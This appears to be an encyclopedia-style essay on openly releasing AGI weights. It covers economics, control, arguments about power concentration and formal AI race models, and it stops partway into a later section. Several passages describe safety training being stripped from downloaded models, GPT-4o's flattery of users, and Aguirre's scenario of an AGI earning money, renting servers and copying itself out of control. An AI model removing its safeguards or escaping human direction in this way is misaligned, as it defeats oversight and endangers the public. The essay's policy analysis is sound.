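# Open-source development of AGI: economic structure and control

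## What open development of AGI means

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is an AI system that does most cognitive work at least as well as human experts. If a developer released one openly, anyone could download its weights, the learned numbers that make it work, and run or change the system without asking. No developer has done this. Several companies publish the weights of weaker models, and at least one, the Chinese firm Z.AI, has AGI as its stated mission, as Tse, Galeev and colleagues note in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026).

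### AGI, weights and compute

Mark Gubrud used the term AGI in a 1997 paper, and Shane Legg coined it independently in 2001, according to *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026). People still disagree about where the threshold lies. Burnell and colleagues, a Google DeepMind group that includes Legg, propose comparing a system with a sample of adults who have finished secondary school, across ten faculties such as memory, reasoning and social cognition. Expert surveys have more often asked about machines that could carry out most professions as well as a typical human, one of several competing definitions listed in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). By some definitions, developers have already reached AGI. Daniela Amodei, president of the AI company Anthropic, has speculated that some commercial models are a kind of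 AGI because the company's model Claude writes code about as well as Anthropic's top engineers, according to *Pathways to AGI* (2026).

Expert-level performance across most cognitive work is a stricter standard than matching a typical worker, and a much broader one than skill at coding. It suits questions about income and control because a system that meets it could do the work that employers now pay their most skilled people to do.

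A current model is a network of simple processing units, and each weight is the strength of one connection between them. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights when the model makes mistakes on its examples. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the first and largest stage of training uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips for weeks or months, and developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Fine-tuning is further training that changes a finished model's behaviour, and it usually costs far less. Inference means running the trained model to produce answers or actions. Training and inference both need compute, meaning chips, data centres and power.

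All this spending produces a set of numbers, called weights, that people can copy like any other file. Anyone with the file and enough compute can run the model. A commercial service adds other components to the model. ChatGPT, for instance, combines several of OpenAI's models with a chat interface, web access and content processing. Filters that block harmful requests are often among these added components, so someone who downloads only the weights does not get the filters.

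### Degrees of openness

Developers can share a model in many ways without releasing everything. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (Solaiman, 2023) arranges the options in six levels, from fully closed to fully open. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses a similar seven-level scale, which the table below follows.

| What outsiders get | What they can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | No direct contact with the model | Flamingo (Google) |
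| Hosted access | Use the model through one application | Midjourney v7 |
| A programming interface | Send requests from their own software | Claude 4 (Anthropic) |
| Fine-tuning through the interface | Adapt the model without holding a copy | GPT-5 (OpenAI) |
| Weights | Run and change the model on their own computers | Llama 4 (Meta), DeepSeek R1 |
| Weights, data and code, with limits on use | Study and repeat the training, within the licence | BLOOM (BigScience) |
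| Weights, data and code, without limits on use | Rebuild, change and share the model for any purpose | OLMo (Allen Institute for AI) |

A closed model is one that users can reach only through a service run by its developer or a partner, which covers the first four rows. An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone may download, whether or not the data and training code are also released. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023) calls the choice between open and closed a false dichotomy, which is fair as a description of what developers release. Control, however, changes sharply at the fifth row. In the first four rows the developer decides who may use the model and how, whereas from the fifth row on, strangers hold copies of the weights. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, accordingly defines a model as open or closed by whether its weights are available.

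"Open source" is a more demanding label than "open-weight". The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has published a definition for AI built on four freedoms: to use a system for any purpose without permission, to study it, to modify it and to share it. People can exercise those freedoms only if they have the materials a developer would want when making changes, so the definition also requires the release of

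- data information: a description of all the training data, detailed enough for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, with directions to whatever data others can obtain
- the complete source code for processing the data, training the system and running it
- the parameters, meaning the weights and other settings, on terms the Initiative approves.

The first item is the contested one, because it does not require all the training data. The Open Source Initiative defends this on largely legal grounds in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions*. It argues that the law often lets developers train on material they may not share, such as medical records, and that requiring every document would confine open-source AI to a tiny niche. Critics reply that training data plays the same role in AI as source code does in software. *Reimagining Open Source and Openness in AI* (Smith,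 Patel and colleagues, 2026) describes the dispute as unresolved.

The dispute hardly matters for the best-known models, because they fail even the looser test. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none supplied the data recipe the definition asks for. Fuller releases do exist. When volunteers tried the definition out on real models, OLMo and Pythia passed, while Llama 2, Grok and Mixtral did not. Mozilla also describes a Swiss public consortium that released a national model's weights, data and training code together. Smith and colleagues observe that such projects typically attract less use than the big corporate models. According to the Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness*, half of the ten most-used models in an earlier Mozilla survey carry a licence that the Initiative approves, but a licence covers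 only what the developer released. If current practices continue, an openly released AGI would come with its weights but without its data recipe.

### What a developer gives up by publishing weights

A developer that hosts its own model sees every request because the model runs on machines the developer controls. That control also gives the developer its other powers over the model, and it loses those powers when it publishes the weights.

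A developer that releases its model's weights can no longer charge for every use. Anyone with enough compute can offer the same model to the public without having to recover training costs. The developer can still sell access, support or a better version, but CSET warns that lost revenue may discourage investment in expensive research. A licence can reserve some commercial rights or forbid some uses, but these terms are harder to enforce than to write. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites reports that people used Meta's open-weight models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence prohibits.

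The developer also can't see what people do with downloaded copies of the model. A host can keep records, look for patterns of abuse and trace an incident to an account. A downloaded copy isn't tied to an account, and the developer may never learn that the copy exists.

Refusing users becomes impossible for the same reason. Hosts check identities, limit requests and ban customers. They also filter inputs and outputs, but a downloader can switch those filters off, as Casper, O'Brien and colleagues explain in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026). Refusals trained into the weights do come with the download, but a user can remove them by fine-tuning.

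Casper and colleagues use two OpenAI models to show why open models are harder to correct after release. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a closed model, and outside evaluators found that the new version flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI went back to the earlier version. It could not do the same with gpt-oss-120b, the open-weight model it released later that year, because a developer can publish a repaired version of an open model but cannot make anyone install it. People were downloading gpt-oss-120b more than three million times a month when the paper appeared.

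Withdrawing an open model also fails to stop determined users. Sites such as Hugging Face, the main library of open models, can delete a model's page, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* counts this as a significant barrier for casual misusers, but copies remain on other sites and private machines. Tse and colleagues point out that nobody can reverse an open release, whereas a developer that keeps a model closed can still open it later. A developer that doubts a model's safety therefore has some reason to wait. The strength of that reason depends on how much benefit people would lose through the delay and whether a rival is about to publish an equally capable model.

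### What the downloader gains

Anyone who downloads the model gains most of the control the developer gave up, but only over that copy. A hospital can run the model on its own machines and keep patient data inside the building. A small language community can fine-tune it for speakers whom commercial developers neglect. Nobody can raise the price of the copy or cut off access to it, even if the developer goes bankrupt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists more worrying possibilities: without the developer's cooperation, another party can remove safety mechanisms, compress the model to make it cheaper to run, build it into an autonomous agent with access to tools, and pass the result on.

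Compute is one of two things that do not come with the model file. Tse and colleagues note that serving and fine-tuning the largest open-weight models takes substantial hardware and expertise, so they expect misuse of those models mainly from well-resourced actors. People with less hardware are limited to weaker models. Mozilla reports that, on a widely used index of model performance, the best model that runs on a single server scored ten points below the top score, and the best that runs on a single graphics chip scored twenty-three points below it.

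Developers of open-weight models also have no duty to release their next model, and some have changed their policies. An organisation that has only the weights can keep fine-tuning them, but it cannot easily rebuild the model with different data or a different design. *Project Greenhouse* (2026), which argues for fully open models, warns that such an organisation could reach a "dead end" if the releases stop. The organisation can therefore use its current copy independently of the developer, but it is much less independent over several generations of models.

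### Open research, open projects and open releases

"Open development" can refer to the way people build a system as well as to what they publish at the end.

A laboratory may publish its methods, code and test results but keep its model's weights private. This directly benefits groups that can afford to train their own models, which for the most capable models means rich companies and states. Publication also helps safety work. Casper and colleagues argue that a rigorous science of managing open-weight models depends on openness about research, methods and evaluations as well as weights.

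An openly run project lets outsiders follow the work, and perhaps take part in it, before the system is finished. *Openness in Artificial Intelligence Models* (Trivedi and Meysenburg, 2024) treats an AI system as both a model and a software project run by the people who maintain it. It suggests adopting public bug tracking, codes of conduct and nonprofit legal structures from open-source software. Participants in such a project would have some say over how an AGI behaves, and they could in principle decide to withhold the final weights. Rivals would also see how close the project was to AGI. That could worsen race dynamics, in which competing developers feel pressure to cut safety work in order to be first, or it could reassure rivals who had thought the project was further ahead.

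Openly releasing a finished system lets the public use it but gives them no part in its design. A company could develop an AGI in secret, use it internally for a year and then publish the weights. Smith and colleagues similarly argue that authority over the design, release and governance of today's open models stays concentrated among their creators and other contributors. Arguments that openness would make AGI democratic usually depend on the development project being open, while the danger that nobody could recall the system comes from open release.

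### The layers of the industry

A model earns nothing until somebody runs it and somebody else finds a use for it. The industry that does this has roughly five layers:

- chips, which designers such as Nvidia supply
- data centres, with the electricity they consume
- models, which laboratories train
- hosting, the business of running models for other people
- applications, the products that workers and consumers use.

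Others divide the AI supply chain differently. Quartz reported that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, described a "five-layer cake" at Davos in 2026, with energy at the bottom. Economists at the Bank for International Settlements put tools for handling data in a separate layer, in a bulletin covered by Central Banking's *US firms dominate entire AI supply chains*. They also find that large American technology firms operate across all the layers, so one company may gain in one layer what it loses in another.

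Publishing a model's weights makes the model free, while the products of the other layers are still sold. It also opens the hosting layer to competition, because the developer can no longer choose who runs the model. Chips and data centres are complements of models, meaning that demand for them rises when models become cheaper. Their owners could therefore profit from a free AGI without having built it. If compute stayed scarce, they would collect rent, which is income above what is needed to keep a resource in use.

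The first of two questions about open AGI is who would earn the income and hold the power that goes with it. The candidates include users, owners of compute, companies that host the models, and firms whose applications already have customers.

The second question is who could restrain the system once its developer no longer can. Governments, hosting companies and chip suppliers all have some control over the machines it would run on. The two questions have partly the same answer, because a company that can refuse to run an AGI can also set a price for running it. Anyone with a strong ability to stop dangerous uses would hold power, so an arrangement that spreads income and power very widely may leave nobody able to do so.

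### How far today's models are a guide

No open AGI exists to study, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems. Some of it applies to AGI almost unchanged. For example, a model's files are equally easy to copy however capable the model is, so releasing AGI openly would be as irreversible as releasing gpt-oss-120b. Quantitative findings from weaker systems are less likely to apply to AGI.

Current AI models mostly assist people at work or compete with other software. A system that did most cognitive work at expert level would compete with experts, so much of the income at stake would be wages. Records of how free software affected the software business describe a smaller and possibly different redistribution of income than open AGI would cause.

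Mozilla estimates that the best open models also trailed the best closed ones by about four months in September 2026, so their effects are those of cheap models that lag the frontier. If an open AGI were released at the frontier, there would be no more capable closed model to compete with it or help defend against its misuse.

Evidence about danger has a similar limit. Analysts often judge a release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds beyond that from existing tools. A low marginal risk for one generation of models is weak evidence of the risk from a much more capable one. CSET notes that some people who favour opening today's models may oppose opening later ones for this reason. Tse and colleagues exclude loss of control, in which an AI system escapes human direction, from their list of risks that openness aggravates, because they find no substantial evidence that open release makes it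 worse. They plan to add it if such evidence appears.

No one knows how much compute an AGI would need. If it ran on a single graphics chip, millions of people could use it privately, and restricting its use would be nearly impossible. If each copy needed a large data centre, openly released weights would mostly benefit the few organisations that own one, and those organisations would be easy to find.

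## Would open AGI spread power? The arguments

The main political argument for open AGI is that it would keep power from collecting in a few hands. Advocates put it in different ways, but most versions share four premises:

1. AGI will give great economic and political power to whoever controls it.
2. If development stays closed, a few companies or states will hold that control.
3. So much power in so few hands would be a serious harm, even if the people holding it meant well.
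4. Open release would give many others the means to compete with those companies and states, to inspect the system and to refuse terms they dislike.

Advocates conclude that developers should release AGI openly, but their premises leave out two conditions that this conclusion needs. Open release must do less damage than the concentration of power it prevents, and there must be no safer remedy that would work about as well. Most of the dispute is about these conditions and about how much people could do with the weights once they had them.

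### What the advocates say

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that societies need many AI assistants for the same reason they need many newspapers. In a 2026 speech at the United Nations, transcribed in *On the importance of Open Source AI* (Belshaw, 2026), he observed that people increasingly ask an AI assistant instead of reading the primary source. Every assistant has biases, and if a handful of American and Chinese companies supply all the assistants, LeCun argues, those companies' biases will shape languages, values and political opinions everywhere. He does not expect human-level AI within two or three years, and his argument does not depend on it, but it would apply more strongly to a system that people trusted for most expert judgements.

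Ben Brooks, who formerly led public policy at the AI company Stability AI, makes an economic case for open models in AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* (2025). Brooks warns of "digital feudalism", in which workers, small businesses and public agencies must automate their work with tools they can only rent. Users of a closed service can't inspect, adapt or control it. If the weights are available, an auditor can look for hidden failures before a hospital or court relies on the model, and specialists can retrain it for their own field. Brooks also cites the privacy of running one's own copy. When Brooks wrote, developers had already shared more than 160,000 modified versions of Alibaba's Qwen models.

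Some of the evidence that closed development concentrates control comes from *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, published in July 2026 by Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks. He notes that training a new frontier model now costs billions of dollars, and that universities can barely get access to systems built on their own research. He also describes a policy under which Anthropic could silently degrade its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic reversed the policy after criticism, but Konwinski objects that the company assumed the decision was its to make.

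Governments can use the same point of control. In June 2026 the Trump administration ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its two most powerful models for all foreign nationals, as Maddyness reported. Access returned within weeks, but foreign customers had no say. Such an order would not have worked on models whose weights were already on foreign machines.

AGI might concentrate power more than railways or the internet did, because rulers and employers have always needed other people's work and AGI could remove that need. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis in which strikes, consumer choice and voting lose force as AI replaces human labour and thought. Open release would not restore that leverage by itself, because a worker whose job an AGI can do loses the power to strike whether the weights are public or private.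 As a substitute, public weights would give people the chance to put an AGI to work for themselves, though the value of that chance depends on what else they own.

These advocates also want somewhat different things. LeCun wants many countries to train a shared model together. Konwinski wants a well-funded "research commons" but doesn't think openness justifies every risk. Brooks wants openness by default but would accept compulsory outside testing before release. None of the three explicitly argues for publishing an AGI's weights regardless of test results.

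### Bostrom's analysis

In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), the philosopher Nick Bostrom examined whether more openness would be good for the world. By openness he mainly meant releasing source code and publishing algorithms and scientific ideas as promptly as practicable. Companies did not yet routinely publish the weights of large models. Outsiders learn less from weights than from published science, but weights give them a working system without the cost of training it. Bostrom's arguments therefore apply best to an AGI project that is run openly, and need some adjustment for the release of a finished system.

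Bostrom thinks almost any increase in openness is good in the short term, because software costs next to nothing to copy and free release lets more people use what already exists. In the medium term, a rule that forced developers to be open could reduce investment, since they could no longer earn monopoly profits from new ideas, but it would also save the cost of patent disputes and duplicated research. He leaves the net effect undecided. He thinks voluntary openness by a single developer probably speeds progress, though he cites one growth model in which free research crowds out an even larger amount of commercial research.

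Bostrom separates two long-term problems. The control problem is how to design AI systems that do what their designers intend. The political problem is how to ensure that the people AI empowers use it for the common good. The argument from concentrated power addresses only the political problem, but Bostrom's main worry about openness concerns the control problem.

If every developer has the same algorithms, they differ mainly in compute and data, so the leaders end up close together. Suppose a safety mechanism takes six months to build and can only be added once the rest of the AGI works. A developer with a two-year lead can stop to build it, but one with a one-month lead can't without letting someone else go first. The more rivals there are, the more likely it is that one of them will skip the safety mechanism. The same problem arises if a safe system runs a hundred times slower than an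 unsafe one. Formal race models capture parts of this argument.

On the political problem, Bostrom agrees that a closer race makes it less likely that one developer will monopolise the benefits. But he adds that who gains influence from openness depends on which input is scarce. If compute is scarce, influence will go to those who already have wealth or state power. If compute is plentiful and AGI needs only one more insight, openness helps small groups, one of which might capture everything.

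A simple model in Bostrom's notes shows how openness can raise the chance of the outcome its advocates fear, a small group in command. Suppose AGI takes *k* key ideas, and a researcher finds any given idea at rate *r* per year. A lone researcher working for *y* years finds a given idea with probability *p* = 1 − e^(−*ry*), and all of them with probability *p*^*k*. A team of *n* researchers finds each idea with probability *q* = 1 − e^(−*rny*), so the team is (*q*/*p*)^*k* times as likely to succeed. If the lone researcher has a 10% chance of finding each idea and the team has ten members, *q* is about 65%. If AGI takes three ideas and everyone works in secret, the team is about 276 times as likely as the lone researcher to succeed. If other people have already published two of the three, the team's advantage falls to about 6.5. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic.

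Openness also makes a "singleton" less likely. This is Bostrom's term for a world order with a single decision-making body at the top, which could be democratic. He thinks losing that possibility might be catastrophic, because some future technology may make destruction easy and defence very hard. Each additional independent owner of advanced AI would then increase the chance that someone uses that technology.

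He argues that the strongest points in favour of openness come from wider engagement. Developers can fool themselves about safety more easily than about capability, which is tested constantly, so outside critics should help most with safety work. A developer that expects to share in a rival's success also has less reason to rush. His separate assessments of each form of openness show that some of these benefits do not require publishing code.

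| What a developer is open about | Bostrom's assessment |
|---|---|
| Science and source code | Good in the near term; close to AGI, it tightens the race and makes pausing harder |
| Data | Much like science and code, with added privacy concerns; many data sets matter to only one application |
| Safety methods and risks | Clearly good, if they do not reveal too much else |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed: society can prepare better, but the race may intensify |
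| Goals, plans and governance | Generally good: it builds trust and favours projects with widely shared aims |

A developer might try to combine the benefits of openness and secrecy by publishing now and closing later, when AGI is near. Bostrom sees some merit in this, since today's findings will have spread by then anyway. But a developer that keeps the option to close has not credibly promised to share AGI, and that promise was a large part of the reason for openness.

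Bostrom's verdict depends on how much weight future generations get. If people not yet born count as much as people now alive, the overriding aim is to reduce existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or a permanent ruin of humanity's prospects. By that standard, he judges that a closer race would have negative effects on both the political problem and control. A Chatham House chapter arguing for open-source AI cites him on the danger of monopoly, which he does raise, but it is not his overall conclusion.

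If people now alive count for much more than future generations, openness looks better. Almost 1% of them die each year, so an earlier arrival of AI that could greatly extend life would save many. The distribution of resources also matters more on this view. A future civilisation's resources may be so vast that even a tiny share would give a person nearly everything resources can provide. Getting some share would then matter far more to that person than turning a small share into a large one, and a close race makes it more likely that everybody gets something. But a catastrophe would also kill people now alive, so this view makes openness more plausible without settling the matter.

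### Equal weights, unequal compute

Suppose an AGI's weights are public and each copy needs an expensive rack of chips. A company with a million racks can run a million expert workers, while a university with ten can run only ten, so the company has far more power even though both have the same weights. David Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West argue, in an abstract that The Living Library reproduces, that openness alone does not disturb the concentration of power in today's AI, and that talk of "open" AI often makes it worse. The computer scientist Boaz Barak, who also wants power spread widely, contrasts AI with the personal computer in Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026). Hobbyists of the 1970s could hope to escape the mainframe because computers were getting smaller and cheaper, whereas leading AI systems and their data centres are getting larger.

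Advocates largely concede this. In an AI Frontiers essay, Brooks accepts that only a few rich firms will be able to build frontier models if progress depends on raw scale. Konwinski accepts that a research commons will not match the largest laboratories' budgets. In a statement published by the AI Alliance, a coalition that promotes open-source AI, LeCun says of open-weight models: "Most of the world downloads the result. Almost no one shapes the process."

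LeCun responds by proposing to pool resources. In the coalition's Project Tapestry, each participant trains on its own data and machines and sends the others only updated model parameters. LeCun predicts that such a collaboration could overtake the closed models. The coalition calls its published findings so far a first result, not a finished answer, so for now the prediction rests mostly on an analogy with the internet, where open-source software displaced the proprietary systems of the 1990s.

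The objection from compute weakens some of the supposed benefits of openness more than others. It most weakens the hope that ordinary people and small countries could compete with the largest owners of chips. It affects inspection fairly little, because an auditor needs only a few copies. Its effect on the power to refuse is somewhere in between. A business that can't afford its own hardware could still switch between hosts offering the same AGI, which is impossible when one developer holds the only copy. But this protects the business only while the hosts are really independent of each other.

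Bostrom points out that some people might favour openness because it makes compute decisive. Chips are spread across many countries, people with money can buy them and governments can find them, whereas any small group could make a secret breakthrough. Anyone who trusts existing states and elites more than a lucky AI laboratory therefore has a reason to prefer a world where hardware matters most. That would move power away from the laboratories, but much of it would go to people who are already rich.

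### Could anyone contain a released AGI?

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who directs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with risks from powerful technology, thinks openly releasing AGI would be one of the most irresponsible acts in history. He argues in *Uncontained AGI Would Replace Humanity* (Aguirre, 2025) that someone will strip out a released AGI's safety training, as people did with each of Meta's Llama models, and that the unrestricted version will then spread. For Llama 2, removing the training took about $200 of computing. Criminals and hostile states will gain an AI with the skills of expert virologists and hackers, which removes a lead that the United States and its allies now hold. The AGI could also act independently by earning money, renting servers and running more copies of itself. Aguirre compares it to an invasive species such as the cane toad, which is very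 hard to remove once introduced to a welcoming environment.

If the last step is right, open release would spread the system, but power would pass to the AGIs rather than to the public.

The usual reply is that many well-meaning users with AGI would hold the dangerous few in check. Sam Altman made this argument when OpenAI launched in 2015. Aguirre answers that the United States and its allies already have excellent physicists and virologists, so they gain little when AGI gives everyone else the same expertise. His answer is persuasive for a well-funded government laboratory, but less so for a small country, hospital or software company that has no such experts and would gain a great deal. Even a rich state could benefit from AGI that did the work of a hundred thousand more security engineers.

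Bostrom raises a different problem with the idea that many AIs would check each other. If the AIs are copies of one template, they may share the same flaw. This applies especially to a single published AGI, because everyone would be running the same file or something derived from it. Bostrom also notes that systems can fail through their interactions, as simple trading programs did in the 2010 Flash Crash on the American stock market.

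Brooks replies that a model's developer is only one line of defence. Banks can block payments, security firms can repair software, and companies that make DNA to order can screen their customers. He adds that governments should restrict a general-purpose technology only on confident evidence of harm, which he found lacking in 2025. LeCun considers the dangers overstated. The outside defences would still exist with AGI, but they would face far more capable attackers. The demand for confident evidence is less persuasive for AGI, because Brooks relied partly on the view that the best models of the day gave bad actors only a negligible advantage. A system with a human expert's command of virology would give them a larger one. A release also cannot be undone, so the evidence could arrive too late to act on.

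Aguirre describes how an AGI might come to act for itself but doesn't estimate how likely that is, and Tse and colleagues saw no substantial evidence that openness makes loss of control worse. Aguirre's argument also applies to closed AGIs, which he expects to leak or copy themselves out. He concludes that nobody should build AGI until it can definitely be kept under control. Someone who accepts his argument has nearly as much reason to oppose a closed AGI as an open one.

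### Fast takeoff and unsolved control

The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander made an earlier version of the safety objection in *Should AI Be Open?* (Slate Star Codex, 2015), just after OpenAI was announced. OpenAI's founders had worried about a "Dr. Evil" who would use AI for bad ends. Alexander thought the greater danger was "Dr. Amoral", who means no harm but skips the safety work to finish first. In his example, "Dr. Good" discovers how to build a very powerful AI but waits to switch it on until testing is complete. If Dr. Good publishes the design, Dr. Amoral can switch the AI on the same day, so openness lets the least careful person with the ability to do this set the pace for everyone.

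The objection assumes that control is unsolved, so a system switched on too early might pursue goals nobody intended and resist correction. It also assumes a "hard takeoff", a very rapid jump from modest ability to far beyond human ability. Alexander accepts that open development would usefully prevent monopoly if takeoff were slow and control were easy. In a hard takeoff, there would be too little time between the first useful AI and the loss of human control for wide ownership to matter. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever accepted this reasoning in an email quoted by Willison (2024), writing that it would make sense to be less open as AGI came closer.

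Alexander also argued that even a world run by Google would be far less bad than human extinction. He added that monopolies may not last, since Microsoft once seemed unbeatable and then lost ground to Apple and Google, and governments can break up companies that grow too strong. This part of the essay is weaker, because a government can't be relied on to break up a monopoly it controls, and a company whose AGI could do most government work would be harder to discipline than Microsoft was.

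Experts surveyed more recently rated concentration of power among the most severe AI risks. In late 2025 Saeri and colleagues ran a Delphi study, a survey in which participants answer anonymously, read each other's reasons and then revise their answers. It had 272 participants and covered 24 kinds of AI risk. "Power centralization", defined to include unfair distribution of benefits, came fourth by expected severity, at 3.47 on a five-point scale. The three risks above it (dangerous capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks) all scored 3.49, so the order of the four means very little.

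Participants gave power centralisation an 18% chance of causing a catastrophe by 2030 on current trends, and 11% if governments and companies took practical, cost-effective precautions. For competitive races the estimate fell further, from 17% to 7%. When the experts picked their three greatest concerns, 23.5% included power centralisation, second only to weapons and cyberattacks at 26.8%. A catastrophe meant, for example, a million deaths, $100 billion in losses or a global collapse of democracy. That is far short of extinction, so the results do not refute Alexander's comparison, but they do support the premise that concentration is a serious harm. They do little to help choose a remedy, because open release might reduce one of the four top risks while making the other three worse.

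Alexander's critics gave two different replies on takeoff. The computer scientist Hibbard (2016) argued in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence* that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing, so a careless person could not simply download a design and run it. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), LeCun replies that human-level AI is still a scientific problem that no small team will solve in secret. He adds that nobody has a monopoly on good ideas and that a developer that hides its work slows itself down. This is a reason to doubt a sudden breakthrough in a closed laboratory and a good reason for open research, but it is less relevant to what happens when a finished AGI goes online for anyone to download.

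Alexander has since moved from opposition to neutrality. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, he explains that he had assumed AI would consist of algorithms that could leak and that anybody could then improve. Training instead turned out to take enormous compute, so people who download a model can use it but can't easily become a frontier laboratory. He thinks open models may determine whether people enter the AGI era as "free yeomen" or "corporate serfs", and he expects governments to restrict open weights quickly after a first serious attack.

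Much of that neutrality depends on open models trailing closed ones. Alexander estimates the gap at about six months, somewhat longer than Mozilla's estimate. During that time, the developers of closed models could discover a danger and prepare for it. An open AGI released at the frontier would remove the gap. Alexander also expects early attacks to be small enough to serve as warnings, but admits that progress might be too fast for any warning to come in time.

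Hardware requirements that limit the harm a careless individual can do with an AGI's weights also limit the good an ordinary person can do with them. Advocates of openness therefore can't assume that hardware is expensive when they answer the safety objection and cheap when they answer the objection about inequality. Their case is strongest if thousands of organisations can afford to run an AGI and all of them are visible enough for governments to supervise.

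### Other ways to spread power

Anyone who fears concentrated power still has to compare open release with the alternatives. According to GovAI's profile, *Elizabeth Seger*, a paper by Seger and colleagues on open-sourcing highly capable models weighs the risks and benefits of open-sourcing alongside other methods of pursuing the same objectives. This framing treats openness as one means among several, although Seger is often read as an advocate of wider access.

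Competition between closed projects is an alternative to open release that would keep some power dispersed even if no project released its weights. *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), from the research group Forethought, compares a single merged project with several rival ones. Rivals have the expertise and the motive to expose each other's misconduct, and each must sell good services cheaply or lose customers. A merged project would lack these pressures and would probably work more closely with the American government, so a small group would find it easier to build secret loyalties into the AI or to attempt a coup.

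The case for merging is that it would reduce racing between Western companies and that one project might be easier to guard. Forethought doubts that either benefit would be large, because China might respond by speeding up and a single project would be a more tempting target for spies. Its best guess, which it says is very uncertain, is that merging would be "probably net bad". That guess depends partly on a fairly low estimate, under 10%, of the chance that misaligned AI causes disaster. A reader who puts that chance at 40% might reasonably prefer one slow and careful project.

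Forethought's three criteria can also be applied to open release, which it did not assess. Open release would give outsiders more independent access than competing closed projects would. It would be worse for security, because anyone could download the model without having to steal it. On racing, a developer that publishes its best model gives up part of its lead and so has less room to pause, which was also Bostrom's concern.

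Public ownership would put some capacity to build and run AI under democratic control. In 2024, Chatham House recommended it alongside open source, and saw public research institutes and supercomputing centres as among the few bodies able to compete with the largest companies. The training costs that Konwinski reported two years later make that claim harder to believe for most countries acting alone. Muldoon, in *Democratising AI?*, lists three obstacles to social ownership: growing corporate power, rivalry between states, and the structure of the supply chain. Public ownership of AGI could also shift concentrated power from companies to a government. Citizens would then depend on courts and elections to restrain that government, and those are weakest in the countries where the danger is greatest.

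A single supervised project could try to build in limits on itself. Forethought suggests letting many companies fine-tune the project's models and compete to sell them, restricting the project's right to earn money or fund lobbying, and publishing its risk analyses. But such limits would be a matter of policy, and a project that had become powerful enough could drop them. By contrast, nobody can revoke an open release, which protects the public against a developer that changes its mind but also prevents a responsible government from correcting a mistake.

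Some designs fall between these. Forethought proposes that a leading developer might have to sell rivals the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. This would limit the developer's lead, and the weights would go to a few known organisations that could be required to guard them. Özcan and colleagues propose opening a model in tiers as its developer demonstrates that it is safe. An AGI might then stay closed for years, and the people who decided when it was safe enough to open would hold a good deal of power in the meantime.

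## Formal models of an AI race and the effect of openness

Bostrom's main worry about openness was that it would shrink the leading developer's lead and leave no time for safety work. Several groups have modeled these race dynamics as mathematical games. Nobody knows the right parameter values, so the results are not forecasts. The models are useful for making explicit what pushes a developer to hurry, and open release would change several of those pressures at once.

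### Racing to the precipice

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) describes a simple model that much later work builds on. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first AI. Each team has a random capability *c* between 0 and a maximum *μ*, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

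A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is what Armstrong and colleagues call "enmity". At *e* = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's victory is as bad as a disaster. The maximum *μ* measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. If *μ* is small, a mediocre team can win by dropping its precautions.

The teams play a Nash equilibrium, meaning that each picks the safety level that serves it best given what the others pick. The safety levels they choose depend on what they know about capabilities. In the table, *x* is a team's own capability, Δ is the leader's lead over the runner-up, *k* is *en* − *e* + 1, and safety can't exceed 1.

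| Teams know | Safety chosen | Probability of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability, not even their own | *μ*/(*en*) | 1 − *μ*/(*en*) if *μ* < *en*; otherwise 0 |
| Only their own | *x*/*k* | 1 − *nμ*/((*n*+1)*k*) if *μ* < *k*; otherwise *k*^*n*/((*n*+1)*μ*^*n*) |
| Everyone's | Δ/*e*, for the leader | 1 − *μ*/(*e*(*n*+1)) if *μ* < *e*; otherwise the same plus (*μ*−*e*)^(*n*+1)/(*e*(*n*+1)*μ*^*n*) |

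The top row comes from comparing the gain and loss from a small cut in safety, ε. The cut raises a team's chance of winning by ε/*μ*, and winning instead of losing is worth *se*. But the team has a 1/*n* chance of winning without the cut, and in that case the cut only adds a risk of ε. The expected gain and loss are equal when *s* = *μ*/(*en*).

When everyone's capability is public, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by choosing a safety level below *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety level. Winning is therefore worth at most *s* − Δ to the runner-up, while losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. If *s* is no higher than Δ/*e*, losing is at least as good as winning, and the runner-up doesn't try to overtake. The leader chooses the highest safety level that meets this condition.

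### A large lead and a small one

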